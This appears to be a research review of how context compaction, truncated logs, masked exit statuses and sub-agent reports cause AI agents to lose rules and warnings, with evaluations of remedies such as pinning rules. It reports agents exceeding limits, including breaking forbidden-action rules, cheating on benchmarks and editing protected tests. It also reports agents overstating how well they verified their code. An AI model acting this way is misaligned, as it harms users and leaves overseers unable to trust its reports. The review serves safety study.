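In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed each of their 15 rules at the start of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chats, tool use and online research. Compaction kept an average of 17% of the rules across very different methods, including two that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini, given a prompt with a section for constraints, kept 98% of the rules in online research and 88% in tool use, but only 7% in chats.

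To see whether retention affected behaviour, the researchers let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to requests that tested six of the rules.

| What the model received | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history that never contained the rule | 27.8% |
| Full history with the rule in it | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule in it | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

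Compaction removed nearly all of the rule's effect. But the model also broke the rule about a quarter of the time when it had the full history, and it broke it least often when it had a summary followed by the rule. A perfect reader could never do better with a summary than with the full history, because a summary adds no information to the history. Real models overlook things in long texts, so a shorter context can help them as long as it contains the rule.

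### The model that writes the summary

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether compaction alone could make agents break rules. Each test began with a workplace rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a stretch of routine work, the user asked for something the rule forbade, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's tool call, so no one had to judge whether the agent had broken the rule.

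Chen ran nine such tasks three times on each of seven models. When the rule was in context, no agent broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. The rates after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

Violations of rules that only the company could have supplied, such as spending limits or a ban on outside email, rose by 50 percentage points and accounted for almost all of the increase. Violations of four more familiar prohibitions, such as the one against disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because the models usually refuse such requests even without a rule. A test that uses only obvious dangers would therefore miss most of the problem.

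Chen also showed that the missing rule caused the violations, not just the length of the history. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it had an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary that left the rule out, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the violation rate for the five company-specific rules, with 15 runs per cell.

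| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% | 60% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% | 53% |

GLM's good record came from its own summaries. When it acted on a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rule about half the time. On average, changing the summariser made about twice as much difference as changing the agent. But the agent still mattered. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Chen's conclusion that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure is therefore slightly too strong.

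The 30% figure also depends on how short the summaries are. With a limit of 300 words, the rule survived 88% of the time and agents broke it in 7% of runs. With a limit of 15 words, the rule survived 23% of the time and agents broke it in 28% of runs. Few real summaries are as short as 15 words, but a real agent may compact its history many times. In another of Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

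### Long tasks in which the score barely moves

Salle and colleagues studied longer and more realistic tasks. Their agents ran for hours on three benchmarks, which involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding software from scratch and training small language models. The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

The threshold made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a window of the same size but rarely compacted its context, so its results are little evidence of the threshold's effect. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 or above.

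The software benchmark gives agents three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Part of this rise may come from a change in the mix of models, since the two GPT models compacted far more often than Claude and also dropped more rules.

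| Model | Average number of rules missing from a summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

It is much less clear that losing a rule made agents more likely to break it. Salle and colleagues followed each rule from one compaction to the next, excluding runs that had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the latest summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. The difference could easily be due to chance. The result was similar in the real coding sessions, where agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%).

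Compaction can't explain most of Claude Opus 4.6's cheating, because the model broke a rule before the first compaction in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may sometimes cause the loss of the rule, since an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to restate it. The forgetting would then be self-serving, but nobody has tested this idea.

The small effect here is consistent with Chen's large one because the user in Chen's tests always asks for something the rule forbids. Such requests may be rare in ordinary work, and half of the instructions dropped in the coding sessions never became relevant again. In one set of Chen's runs, summaries dropped the rule 78% of the time, and agents broke it in 40% of those cases. At those rates, if one session in a hundred included a forbidden request, agents would break the rule in about 0.3% of sessions.

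Newer models have since replaced those used in all three studies. The large gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that better models may keep more rules, though the two differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Why standard benchmarks miss the loss

Most long benchmarks give the agent one fixed goal and no further user instructions, and let it save its work in files. After a compaction, the agent can reread those files to see what it has built and what is missing. A rule against doing something usually leaves no trace in the files, so the agent can't recover it that way.

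The loss does not show in the score, because the score depends on the finished product. An agent that forgets that it is not allowed to use the internet can still build a program that passes every test, and might even find the job easier. When Salle and colleagues gave rule-breaking runs a score of zero, average scores fell as compactions accumulated, from 0.03 below the task average in runs with no compactions to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more. The original scores stayed roughly level. This is weak evidence that compaction does harm, since runs with many compactions are also longer and give an agent more time to cheat. But it does show that benchmark scores can stay stable while agents break rules more often.

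### Four remedies

| Remedy | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The harness keeps the rule outside the summary | Violations fell from 30% to 0% (Chen) | Someone has identified the rule |
| A second model extracts rules as the user states them | 90–95% of rules survived (Wang and colleagues) | The rule comes from the user |
| The user restates the rule | Sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30% to 13% (Wang and colleagues) | The user knows that compaction has happened |
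| The harness saves the full history to disk | Task scores no better than with an ordinary summary (Salle and colleagues) | The agent thinks of looking |

Chen calls the first remedy pinning. The harness stores the rule separately and puts it back word for word after every compaction, which takes about 47 tokens in these tests. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the ordinary history. It also worked when the harness pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. But pinning only helps with rules that someone has recognised and can quote.

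Developers can get the same protection for rules they know in advance by putting them in the system prompt, if the harness doesn't compact that prompt. Violations did not rise for rules placed there, but they rose by 50 points for rules in a user's message and by 33 points for rules in a tool's output. The 33-point rise is the closest these studies come to measuring lost warnings, because agents usually find warnings in tool output too.

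The second remedy automates the search for rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any standing rule to a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The agent followed the rules in 93–96% of tests, up from about 54%. The extractor reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a warning in a file or an error message. It missed about one in eight rules about actions, its weakest category. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the list only grows, so it may keep a rule that the user has since withdrawn.

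Restating a rule after compaction needs no new software, but it relies on a person who may not notice that compaction has happened. Users can also make a rule more likely to survive compaction by stating it later in the conversation. With the best of the open-weight summarisers, a rule in a tool-use history survived 36% of the time if it was in the first message, 57% if it was in the middle and 80% if it was in the last. Calling the rule important also helped, as did repeating it, though most of the benefit of repetition came from the first ten repeats and there was little more after about 30.

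If the history is saved to disk, the agent can in principle look up anything it has forgotten. Salle and colleagues included the saved copy's location in the summary. Scores on the research papers stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but fell from 0.38 to 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These scores don't show whether the agents recovered any rules. They may not have, because an agent has no reason to search for a rule's wording unless it remembers that the rule exists.

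A shield does not depend on the agent's memory. Wang and colleagues' deletion tool required no confirmation, so only the agent's memory of the rule protected the emails. If the tool had required the user's approval, the emails would still have been protected after the agent forgot the rule.

### Errors that never reach the agent

Compaction removes information that the agent has already read. An agent can also lose information before reading it, by running a command in a way that hides the result.

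Programs report success or failure through a number called the exit status. Coding agents often send a program's output through a second command, `tail`, which saves space in the context window by showing only the last lines. The system then normally reports the exit status of `tail`, which succeeds even if the first program failed.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) measured this in a controlled experiment in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. In one software project, the instruction file for agents named a test folder that the developers had since moved. Agents that ran the outdated command tested nothing, but the system reported success because they used `tail`. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its own repair ran no tests.

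The loss was usually temporary. The remaining output still showed that no tests had run, and the agents generally found the right folder within a few steps. They fixed the bug in nearly every run, though Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls. None corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would run into the same problem. The experiment covered only three outdated instructions, and just one was a test command, so the rate of 19 in 40 is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

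*Failure as a Process* (2026) describes an agent whose command to enter a project folder failed without producing any output. The agent took this to mean that the command had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. The mistake happened at step 2, but the agent didn't see an error until step 23. This is a single case, chosen as an illustration.

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) gives a similar example from a personal-assistant system. A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system was blocking access to a disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the assistant system recorded this as "normal/empty". Wu's solution was to record separately whether a tool had been denied access.

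Program code can also hide errors. When something goes wrong, a program usually raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it and continues. In one of Wu's cases, an automated tool added a faulty line to eight scripts. Each script caught the resulting exception and skipped a new validation step, and all the tests still passed. In another, a report counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it showed everything as fine.

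Wu documents 22 such incidents over eight weeks in one system. The evidence is anecdotal because Wu selected the incidents for being silent and no independent reviewer checked the classifications. The incidents illustrate how errors can disappear, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined code changes that agents had submitted to software projects. Tests never ran 86% of the error-handling code in the Java changes and 81% in the Python ones. If error-handling code in these changes caught an exception and concealed it, the tests would usually not reveal the problem.

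### Shortened logs and missing tests

Harnesses also shorten long outputs before passing them to the model. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) limits a command's output to 30,000 characters and keeps the beginning and the end. The model therefore receives only a tenth of a 300,000-character log, without any warning that was in the middle. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, removes repeated messages and internal details from test errors, then cuts the rest to 3,000 characters so that the important failure is easy to find.

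These limits are a trade-off, because a long log fills the context window and brings the next compaction closer, which may remove something more important. Both sources describe a design but don't measure how often a cut removes a warning. The model can often ask for the missing part, but only if it can tell that something is missing.

An agent may also conclude too much from partial information. In *AgentLens* (2026), reviewers examined the records of coding agents. In 13 of 32 reviews, the agent had overstated how well it had checked its code, for instance by announcing a successful build based on a few ambiguous lines at the end of a log. The sample is small, but the review was systematic.

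Deleting or disabling a test removes the warnings it would have given about future mistakes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* found that in Java changes whose tests did not improve coverage, agents deleted 2.6 times as many tests as they added. The count doesn't show why, and some of those tests may have been obsolete. In *AgentLens*, agents broke explicit limits in six reviews, in some cases by editing tests they had been told not to touch. An agent that dismisses a failing test, as many did in *FEATUREARC*, can still look at it again, but if it deletes the test, that warning won't appear in later runs.

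### Reports from sub-agents

An agent can hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own context window, and receive a short report from each. Salle and colleagues mention this as an alternative to compaction because it slows the growth of the main agent's history, but they leave it for future work.

A sub-agent's reports could lose warnings for the same reason that summaries do. It has to decide what to include before it knows what the main agent will need. The main agent is also worse off than an agent that has compacted its own history, because it never saw the original evidence and may not know what to ask about. If a warning must pass through three reports and each has an 80% chance of including it, it reaches the main agent only about half the time.

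That calculation is only an illustration, and the closest real case comes from ordinary software. In Wu's system, a nightly job failed for two days because other jobs had used up the daily quota with a model provider. The provider's reply included this reason, but three layers of software each dropped part of the error as they passed it along, and the operator's alert read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". A main agent could protect itself by asking for the raw output of any check it relies on, but reading that output would use up some of the context that delegating was supposed to save.
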